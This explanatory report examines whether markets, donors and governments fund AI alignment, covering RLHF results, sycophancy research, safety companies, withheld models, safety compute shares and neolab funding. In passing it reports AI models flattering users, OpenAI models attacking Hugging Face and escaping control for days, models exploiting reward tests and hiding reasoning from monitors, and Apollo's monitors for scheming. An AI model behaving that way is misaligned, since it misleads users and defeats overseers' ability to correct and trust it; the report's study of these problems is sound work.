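1. Forty contractors wrote good answers to prompts, such as requests for a story or a summary. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
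3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores.

Contractors then compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data wasn't used in training. They preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. In tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT models added information that wasn't in the source 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

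For the largest model, the new training took less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3 had. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones.

The training did impose an alignment tax: scores fell on two tests of reading comprehension, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and French-to-English translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in more of GPT-3's original training on ordinary text, but the models remained behind GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use less aligned models. OpenAI probably lost few sales to the tax in this case, because classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming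 made up about 57%.

The comparison measured what paid contractors liked, which is not quite what customers would pay for. The contractors didn't know why each customer had asked, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. They could also prefer a model that was no more truthful. The 1.3-billion-weight model they preferred to GPT-3 did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size on a test of common misconceptions, although the larger InstructGPT models did better. When a researcher asked the largest InstructGPT model why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories.

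Training on people's preferences has since become a standard part of building a language model. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit research institute, calls it a key step but warns that it can weaken a safeguard or strengthen a behaviour nobody thought to test for. Millions of users can also now rate answers with thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, which gives labs a much larger source of ratings than 40 contractors.

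### Flattery

A user who presses thumbs-up may be rewarding the model for agreeing with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 11 models, including GPT-5 and earlier versions of Claude and Gemini. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. In another test, the models endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or irresponsible actions, counting only answers that took a clear side.

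In one experiment, the researchers had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own life with one of two versions of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. They had instructed one version to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and the other to treat it as unreasonable. After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

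When 804 people read advice about an imagined quarrel, the effects on their judgement were larger and the effects on their ratings were similar. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment when they published the work in *Science*, telling some of its 801 participants that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much.

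Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because flattery brings users back. Their experiments support this only in part. The comparison model disapproved of the user, so people may have disliked criticism more than they liked flattery, and they might have been just as happy with tactful, balanced advice. Participants also didn't have to pay for anything or return. The 13% difference is about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

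Many participants didn't seem to recognise flattery. They described the agreeable model as objective or fair about as often as they did the other one. This result is more worrying for the market view, because customers who want honest advice can't pay extra for it if they can't tell it from flattery.

OpenAI had the same difficulty with real users in April 2025. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a GPT-4o update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in reinforcement learning. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse.

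OpenAI's automatic tests found nothing wrong, and the small group of users who tried the GPT‑4o update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday it changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

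OpenAI had not wanted a flattering model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its published rules for model behaviour had a section against sycophancy. He was concerned that it had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". By that account, customers' ratings had made the model less aligned with its developer's intentions.

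OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update is some evidence for the market view, since flattery became a problem for the company once it was obvious. OpenAI also promised to block future releases over such behaviour, even if users in trials liked it. Less obvious flattery can last longer. Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update, and it already gave answers excusing people whom Reddit readers had blamed.

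Businesses may be less tempted by flattery than individuals, because a company loses money if its assistant agrees with a mistaken sales forecast. But the manager who made the forecast may also be the one who evaluates the assistant.

### Companies that sell safety

Sales of separate safety products would measure more directly what customers will pay. Goodfire, one of the best-funded sellers, works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. It raised $50 million, partly from Anthropic, less than a year after its founding, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

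Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the second round, describes two uses for its tools. One is to find the parts of a model that produce an unwanted behaviour, change them and monitor the result. Goodfire used this approach to halve the number of facts a language model made up. The other is to extract scientific knowledge from models that have learned things people don't know. Goodfire found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model built by the company Prima Mente.

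A customer could want either of these without caring about the safety of future AI, and the search for disease markers is not safety work at all. Goodfire names partners such as Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic but doesn't report its revenue, so its funding is evidence of what investors expect, not what customers have paid. The company hopes interpretability will show how a model would behave in situations that testers can't recreate. That would be very useful for controlling more capable systems, but reducing invented facts in a current model is only weak evidence that interpretability can do this.

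Stronger evidence of demand came from OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff tried to understand why OpenAI's models had caused security breaches, including the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. At that price, OpenAI evidently saw great value in learning why its models had misbehaved. But it became interested after the breaches, and a lab that owned Goodfire could keep later discoveries from its rivals.

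Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. A charity sponsored it at first, and it then became a public benefit corporation. Apollo's head, Hobbhahn, argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that some tools can both make a profit and make future AI safer. He thinks the most promising are monitors for AI agents.

Few customers would buy a tool just to catch scheming inside a frontier lab. Many want to stop their AI from leaking private information or obeying attackers who trick it into ignoring its rules. If similar methods can detect both kinds of failure, sales to these customers will fund work on scheming. Common failures also provide much more data to learn from than rare ones. Hobbhahn compares the possible market to computer security, which accounts for about 5–10% of IT spending, though he accepts that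 the market will be much smaller if alignment turns out to be easy.

The argument depends on AGI being a scaled-up version of today's language models. Hobbhahn says it should not convince anyone who thinks safety mainly needs new theory, and he is less sure that it holds for superintelligence. He expects many businesses to want monitoring but admits that this "has not yet been verified in practice". If customers want something different from what safety requires, a company that depends on them will give up progress on safety for short-term profit, and Hobbhahn thinks safety products would then do more harm than good.

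One reader of the essay, who was also considering building monitors, worried that the monitors would mostly make AI reliable enough for more businesses to use, which might increase the labs' income. The reader suggested asking whether a lab that didn't care about safety would build the same product anyway. Apollo replied that its monitors were unlikely to advance the most capable models, since hundreds of lab employees already work on that full time. This does not fully answer the objection, because a lab could spend the extra income from more reliable products on training its next model.

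Another reader thought safety companies should begin by selling whatever customers want, then use the money and staff to build a more useful safety product. This would get the company customers, but the company could lose them when it changed direction.

### Sales that safety prevented

In early 2026, Anthropic lost a very large customer over limits on how its models could be used. It had been renegotiating its contract with the US Department of Defense, and the two sides disagreed about using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Defence secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline, and when it passed without an agreement, he announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. President Trump told every federal agency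 to stop using its technology.

The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) reports that the government had previously given this label only to companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei. The department relied on two laws, and a federal court blocked its use of one, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. In April, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington had left the designation under the other law in force for the time being.

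In September the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). HSF Kramer's November briefing, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. It also reports that in August a federal court in California ruled that the parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

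Anthropic's limits would mainly have protected people outside the contract, such as those the government might watch. The government, as the customer, had no need to pay for that protection and tried to remove it. It also raised concerns about Anthropic's influence over its models. A developer that can still change a model after selling it can correct the model's faults, which makes the model alignment-friendly from the developer's point of view, but a buyer that distrusts the developer may see the same ability as a defect.

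Anthropic survived the dispute. Newcomer's *Competing ARR Estimates & Fuzzy Valuation Math in the Spotlight* reports that by October, investors and customers believed its revenue was roughly level with OpenAI's. Some customers may have chosen Anthropic because it stood by its limits, but the popularity of its coding agent could also explain the growth.

In June 2026 the government intervened for nearly the opposite reason, because it considered some models too dangerous to sell freely. Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because officials feared people would use it for cyberattacks. Altman told staff that the government would approve customers one at a time during a preview, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The government had blocked Anthropic's Fable model earlier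 that month because of the same fear.

Customers had not asked for these restrictions. Legion, a start-up that makes legal software, sued the government over its bans on Fable and another Anthropic model, Mythos, arguing that they threatened the company's existence. The externality argument would predict this lawsuit, because Legion bore the whole cost of losing the models while the danger of a cyberattack fell mostly on other people.

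By November, many people inside the labs doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest models, according to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, which cites more than two dozen sources. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two of their worries, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit the tests used to reward it, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

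On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training some systems and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to bring it up to its safety standards, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Anthropic said that it might also hold back releases at a commercial cost. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that another option under discussion was to give limited access to the strongest models only to businesses, scientists and mathematicians.

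These delays give labs a commercial reason to pay for harder safety research. A lab that has spent heavily on a model it can't control would earn more if it found a way to control it. That supports the claim that alignment could decide who wins the race to AGI, at least while labs or the government block the release of unsafe models. It does not show that customers demand alignment, because they never had the chance to reject the unreleased models, and some might have bought them.

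A lab can also benefit from a model without selling it. An unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician at Anthropic prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and labs use their own models for AI research. The more a lab gains this way, the less it needs to make a model safe enough for customers. Anthropic has pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

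### What buyers can observe

Customers have paid for models that follow instructions and make fewer mistakes. They are less ready to pay for properties that don't show up in the answers they receive, or that matter mainly to other people.

| Property | What a buyer can observe |
| --- | --- |
| Following instructions | Usually clear from the answer |
| Not inventing facts | Clear if the buyer checks; a business can count errors over many answers |
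| Giving honest advice instead of flattery | Hard to see in one conversation; easier if the buyer also asks for advice from the other person's side |
| Protecting outsiders | Sometimes visible, but the buyer may have no reason to look or may prefer fewer limits |
| Behaving the same way when nobody is watching | Not visible in ordinary use, and a model that recognises tests may pass them |
| Staying under control as models become more capable | Not observable in the product on sale |

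A buyer can partly make up for this by watching the developer. A lab that delays a model or gives up a contract shows that it will accept a commercial loss for safety. But even a careful lab may not know how to control its next model, and good behaviour in today's products may not carry over to that model.

Better measurements could move some properties up the table. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require labs to test models for sycophancy before release. Publishing a model's score would help people find honest advice if they want it, though others might use the score to choose the model that agrees with them most.

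## How much labs, donors and governments spend on safety research

If near-term safety work is easier to fund than long-term work, labs probably spend most of their safety money on current models. But they publish little about how much they spend on safety, and less about how they divide that spending.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) provides one of the few figures. From 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). Safety work includes alignment, interpretability and model testing (Infobae, *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*, 2026).

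The percentage leaves out the computing that serves customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and its own use in the first half of 2026. If all of that spending was for research and the July week was typical, safety computing cost about $360 million in six months, not counting salaries.

Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic calls the 6% conservative, because the company classified computing as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Incremental safety work such as RLHF often advances both, so a lab using Anthropic's rule might record little of it as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which any computing that improves capabilities counts as capability work even if it also improves safety.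 Under either rule, a lab could spend heavily on making its current products safer and still report a low safety share.

The count can also leave out theoretical work. Anthropic cautions that safety research may take a lot of time but less computing than training a frontier model. A researcher who spends a year trying to prove that some training method can't produce deception may need only a laptop. Readers therefore can't tell from the 6% whether near-term or long-term safety research gets more money.

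One week is also a small sample. A lab training a large model that week would report a lower safety share than a lab testing a finished one, even if both spent the same on safety over the year. Anthropic plans to keep publishing the figure, which would at least show whether the share is rising.

The safety share was about 12% for research that AI carried out itself. By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. The higher safety share might mean that safety projects suit AI agents unusually well, in which case automation would help safety research more than capability research. It might also mean only that people still run the largest training jobs, which use a lot of computing.

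### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. A new "superalignment" team would look for ways to control AI more capable than all of humanity combined. No such AI existed, so the research was long-term and had no customers waiting for its results.

The promise was smaller than it sounds because it was based on the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. Suppose a company starts with 100 units of computing power and doubles its total every year. Twenty units are 20% of the total in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth, when the company has 800.

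OpenAI also never made clear how to calculate the 20%, according to a source who spoke to Fortune (2024). It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or just 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the computing arriving in the fourth year. All of Fortune's sources agreed that the team never received close to 20% of the July 2023 total. OpenAI's vice president of research, Bob McGrew, repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips than its budget allowed, according to Quartz.

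OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of OpenAI's computing, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. A share that low would have fit the slowest schedule Fortune's source described, in which most of the computing would have arrived in the fourth year, but the team did not last that long.

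In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described its 20% promise as a commitment to AI safety, without tying it to the superalignment team. On that reading, OpenAI could keep the promise by testing current products, without doing any of the long-term research it had announced.

### Paying for failures that have already happened

OpenAI gave up more for safety after its own models misbehaved. Heath (2026) reports in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that in August 2026, a few weeks after some of the models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was holding back its largest reinforcement learning run while it studied what Sam Altman called "various degrees of misalignment". It had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models did. OpenAI did not monitor all its internal use, so monitoring added less than 20% to the computing for internal use overall. Heath still considers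 this substantial and suspects that a listed company's shares would have fallen sharply.

Anthropic also spends computing power on monitoring its models as they work. In August, about 30,000 AI agents at a time were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before an agent could carry it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of them.

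OpenAI's record fits the claim that labs fund near-term safety more readily than long-term safety. It gave the superalignment team much less than it had promised, then paid for monitoring and accepted a delay when the danger was in its own computers. But this evidence comes from only one company, and the two episodes are three years apart. The work in the two episodes is also more similar than the timing suggests. The superalignment team was preparing for AI that people could not easily control, and in 2026 OpenAI was studying models that had escaped its control for several days.

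Long-term research can therefore become near-term research as AI improves, so labs may eventually fund it. This delay in funding does little harm if developers can notice the first failures and recover from them, as Barnett and colleagues expect they can. But if the necessary research takes many years, funding that starts after the first failures may come too late.

### Donors

Donors don't need a financial return, so they can fund safety research earlier, and they lose nothing when others use the results. The largest donors to AI safety gave about $535 million in 2025 and may give more than three times as much in 2026.

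| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Source of the money | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | AI safety research, policy and related work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy people it advises | Projects it recommends to donors, and its own funds |
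| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI | Model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit that also invests | Preventing misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | Reducing the risk of human extinction, including through limits on AI |
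| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | Mostly academic research |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Frequent rounds of grants with a short application |

These are rough estimates. The figure for Coefficient Giving covers only its public grants, and the 2026 figure for Longview assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. Some money is counted twice because large funders give to smaller ones.

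The totals include much more than research. Coefficient Giving is hiring people to work on US AI policy, and the OpenAI Foundation's figure includes biosecurity. The totals also don't separate work on current models from theoretical or exploratory work. The closest to a separate figure for exploratory work is the about $10 million Schmidt Sciences programme for foundational safety research, but "foundational" research can include experiments on current models.

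Even without a split, the funders' priorities show some gaps that donors fill. Tallinn supports work on speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could cost a lab money. Macroscopic Ventures funds research on how advanced AI systems might cooperate with one another, which few customers would ask for. Donors can also support people who don't work for a company. Manifund, a platform for small grants, gave about $6 million in 234 grants in 2025, roughly $26,000 each, and can pay within days. That could fund someone to test an unusual idea for a few months. Coefficient Giving's 226 public grants averaged about $1.8 million, enough to run an organisation.

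Donors have much less influence over research that needs frontier-scale computing. The whole $1.77 billion expected for 2026 would have covered less than two months of Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use at its rate in the first half of the year. The same money pays for more research when it is spent on salaries, theory and small experiments. A grant can also replace money that a lab would have spent anyway, much as the provider's safety data in Tsoy's model saved firms from collecting their own. Donors therefore add the most to safety research when they fund work that labs have little reason to fund themselves.

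Coefficient Giving supplied about three quarters of the 2025 total in the table and may supply more than half in 2026. If its staff think a line of research is unpromising, the researchers have few other places to ask for a large grant.

### Donors who depend on AI companies

Much of the donors' wealth comes from the industry whose risks they want to reduce. The OpenAI Foundation's resources rise and fall with the value of OpenAI. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic. The value of the gifts pledged by Anthropic's founders and staff depends on the company's share price, as does the value of Anthropic's own contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Dario Amodei cites this contribution as a sign that Anthropic will accept costs for the public good. If the 5% refers to all of Anthropic's shares, the contribution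 was worth about $75 billion at the price in the November listing.

Donations from people who hold shares in AI companies grow as those companies become more valuable, which is roughly when the need for safety research grows too. But they would shrink in a crash, when labs and start-ups would also be cutting work that has no paying customers. Donors could avoid this by selling shares early and setting the money aside, though they would give up any later gains and might have to wait until they were allowed to sell.

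A donor with a large stake in a lab also has a reason to favor research that helps the lab over research that might slow it down. Tallinn's support for limits on AI development shows that donors don't always act on that reason. The OpenAI Foundation has a harder choice, because funding work that led to strict limits on OpenAI could leave the Foundation with less money for everything else.

### Governments

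Governments, which have no such stake in particular labs, also fund safety research. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematically checkable safety guarantees. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that began with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities.

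Both programmes include exploratory research of the kind that Trout expects companies and insurers to neglect. Their budgets are small compared with the labs' computing bills, but theoretical work needs less computing. Governments also pay for tests of current models. As with AI research in general, there is no reliable total for government spending on safety.

### Where more safety computing could come from

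In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, though it covers a narrower range of work and measures only computing. To close the gap, a lab would have to take computing from its customers or from research into more capable models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) works out which option would hurt customers less for the same reduction in risk.

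The model covers the same period of AI progress as Gan's model of competing labs, but follows only one lab. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and the lab gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. A regulator wants to reduce the chance that people lose control of AI, but it can't let customers lose more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during the period. It also can't delay any advance in capability by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival catch up.

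The danger in any month, if no catastrophe has happened yet, is

(h + kv) × e^(−S)

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| h | The danger from having a model of the current capability for a month |
| v | How fast capability is rising |
| k | The danger from each unit of added capability |
| S | The safety knowledge that the lab has built up |

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger at every later date. Slower capability research gives S more time to grow before each advance, but it also means more months with each level of model. The danger from added capability, k, depends on how far capability rises, so slowing down does not directly reduce it.

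If the lab uses s% of its computing for safety, it learns at a rate proportional to ½ + ½√(s/5). The rate is 1 at the normal 5% and 1.5 at 20%, so quadrupling safety computing speeds up learning by only 50%. Gan assumes the learning represented by the constant ½ needs no dedicated computing, because a lab also learns by studying models already in use.

In the model, the value of customers' service is proportional to the square root of their share of computing, so cutting that share reduces the value by a smaller percentage. If the regulator cuts the share from 45% to 35.2% (45% multiplied by 0.885²), the service loses 11.5% of its value. Moving the freed computing to safety raises the safety share to 14.8% and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%.

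The regulator does better by shifting more computing to safety research early and returning it later. Safety knowledge gained early protects against almost all of the danger to come, and customers give up less because the lab has fewer computers and weaker models early on.

| Policy | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
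| Customers give up a constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers give up more at first, with one change | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Customers give up more at first, in twelve stages | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage policy lowers it to about 14%. In both cases, the policy roughly halves the danger added up over the whole period. None of these policies delays a more capable model.

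Whether customers should be the ones to give up computing depends on how much they can use after the 18 months, when the lab no longer needs capability research and half of its computing is freed. If customers can use all of the freed computing, their share rises to 95%, and they would lose more from a delay in reaching that share than from giving up some computing now. If they can't use the extra computing, a delay does them little harm, and some computing should come from capability research as well. The break-even point is where customers can use 63.5% of the lab's computing after the period ends.

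At the baseline budget, this choice affects the risk only slightly. Even if customers can't use any of the freed computing, the best twelve-stage policy that also cuts capability research reaches 50.1%, less than a percentage point better than taking everything from customers. The choice matters more when the regulator can ask for larger sacrifices. With a budget three times as large, customers have so little computing left that each further cut hurts them badly, and cutting capability research becomes the smaller sacrifice, however much computing customers could use later.

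Real labs may also differ from the baseline. If capability research takes more than 64% of computing, cutting it by one percentage point causes less delay, and Gan finds that some of the computing for safety should then come from capability research in every case. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. That suggests more safety computing should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and other internal work, so the research share might be below 64%. Estimates put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024 and about half in 2025, so the answer could differ between the two years.

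The risk figures rest on judgement. The 75% again comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%, which makes safety research quite effective. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. If safety knowledge is harder to gain or stops working on stronger models, the same amount of computing would reduce the risk less.

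The model shows why the source of safety knowledge matters, although it does not distinguish near-term from exploratory safety research. If nine tenths of that knowledge came from studying models in use, extra computing power for safety research would add little, and slowing capability research would be the cheaper way to reduce risk, regardless of what customers could use. If most of it came from dedicated research, a larger safety budget would accomplish more.

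Any rule of this kind needs someone to check what counts as safety research. Gan finds that a regulator who must fix the shares in advance loses little by not knowing how productive safety research will be. Not knowing whether safety work also speeds up capability research is worse, and raises catastrophe risk by up to 5.9 percentage points when customers can use all the freed computing.

Dean and Larsen propose that labs log what every chip is doing and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Labs would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects they had classed as something other than capability research. Dean and Larsen warn that labs could still mislabel projects or run them on outside computers, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, an auditor could confirm a large cut in capability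 research, but the error would be as big as the safety share in Gan's baseline.

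## How much money goes to new kinds of AI and how new they are

Spending on new kinds of AI is as hard to classify as spending on safety. Frontier labs don't publish how much of their research departs from current language models. Neolabs announce how much they raise, but the people who add up those amounts disagree about which companies to include.

### Why the totals differ

Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs that have together raised $40 billion, of which $15 billion went to labs pursuing general intelligence. The rest presumably went mostly to labs building specialised models for fields such as biology. By the same count, frontier labs have raised nearly $400 billion.

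*What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a smaller total from The Economist, which counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, with $23 billion between them. Under 35%, or at most ten labs, had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

Leonis Capital's total is much larger because it includes robotics, drug discovery and defence, as well as Mistral, a French company that sells language models and has yearly revenue of about $400 million. *The Virgin Unicorns* includes only labs with no product for sale.

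| Who counted | Which companies | Number | Money raised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VC Cafe, as Ámbito reports | A selection of neolabs, counting only their latest large rounds | 10 | About $11.6 billion |
| The Economist, as Singh reports | Neolabs founded over two years | 29 | $23 billion |
| *The Virgin Unicorns* | AI labs without a product | About 12 | Over $29 billion |
| Radical Ventures | Research-led labs, including specialised ones | Over 40 | $40 billion |
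| Leonis Capital | A broad group, including robotics and defence, since 2024 | 119 | $94.3 billion |

One company can greatly change a funding total. Project Prometheus, co-founded by Jeff Bezos to develop AI for engineering and manufacturing, accounts for $16.2 billion of the $29 billion in *The Virgin Unicorns*. The Economist puts the funding of another lab, Safe Superintelligence, at $8 billion. If the magazine's $23 billion total includes all of that, the other 28 labs have $15 billion between them, less than Prometheus alone has raised. In that case, the magazine must have left Prometheus out or counted only part of its money.

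The totals also go out of date quickly. Since July 2026, Nvidia has invested in Safe Superintelligence and Flapping Airplanes has raised $1 billion, as Ámbito reports. Discovery Loop, founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, has raised $1.2 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Radical Ventures led that investment, so it has a financial interest in the sector looking large and promising.

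Funding has grown fast by any of these counts. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and the release of ChatGPT. Radical Ventures calculates that neolabs raised nearly five times as much in two quarters.

### AMI Labs

Yann LeCun's AMI Labs is developing world models. A language model can write that a glass will break if it falls off a table, because many people have written about broken glasses. A world model would learn this from recordings of falling objects. LeCun favours models that predict a compressed description of the scene instead of every pixel, and ignore details nobody could foresee, such as where each shard lands. A robot could use such a model to compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

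LeCun clashed with Meta's leaders over the direction of research before he left, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). His startup, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and has so far prioritized research on new designs over a commercial product.

Some backers of neolabs think the labs' projects could take five or ten years to mature, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported in February 2026. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts for six labs, gives June 2039 as the median date for AMI's first frontier model, and at least a one in ten chance that AMI never has one. FutureSearch counts a lab that releases its models as having a frontier model once it reaches the top five on a recognised index.

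Those indexes mostly test language models, so AMI could build an excellent world model without meeting the standard, as FutureSearch acknowledges. Its forecast of AMI's funding is easier to interpret. The median forecast is a total of $2.6 billion by the end of 2028, with about a one in ten chance that the lab will have raised no new money by then.

### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems, founded Ineffable Intelligence in late 2025 to build AI that learns from its own experience. Silver calls human data a fossil fuel, meaning that AI will eventually need another source of knowledge. The approach relies on reinforcement learning in detailed simulators, where an AI might be rewarded for winning a game of Go, solving an equation or finding a molecule that binds to its target.

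Frontier labs apply reinforcement learning to models already trained on human writing, whereas Ineffable wants its systems to learn mainly from experience. DeepMind showed that this can work in games, where a program can play millions of times and the winner is always clear. A simulator for running a hospital would be much harder to build, and people would disagree about what to reward.

Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first major fundraising). Daily AI Bites puts its valuation at $5.1 billion. The investors included Nvidia, Google, Sequoia and the British government's Sovereign AI fund. Radical Ventures observes that governments seeking technological independence have made large sums available to AI companies. An investor with that goal may value a British lab even if its shares do badly.

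The company has no product. FutureSearch's median forecast for a frontier model is October 2036, and the early end of its range is August 2029. It attributes the late median to the time a lab that rejects language models needs to produce something leaderboards can measure. It expects the first signs of progress to be results in reinforcement learning.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised much more money than AMI Labs or Ineffable but has said much less about what it is building. Ilya Sutskever and his co-founders started it in June 2024 solely to develop safe superintelligence. Sutskever believes making models larger has reached its limits, because today's models do well on tests and then fail unpredictably in real work. SSI is looking for a new principle of machine learning that would make AI more robust, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence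 raises $5 billion from Nvidia*. Sutskever has said the work concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions.

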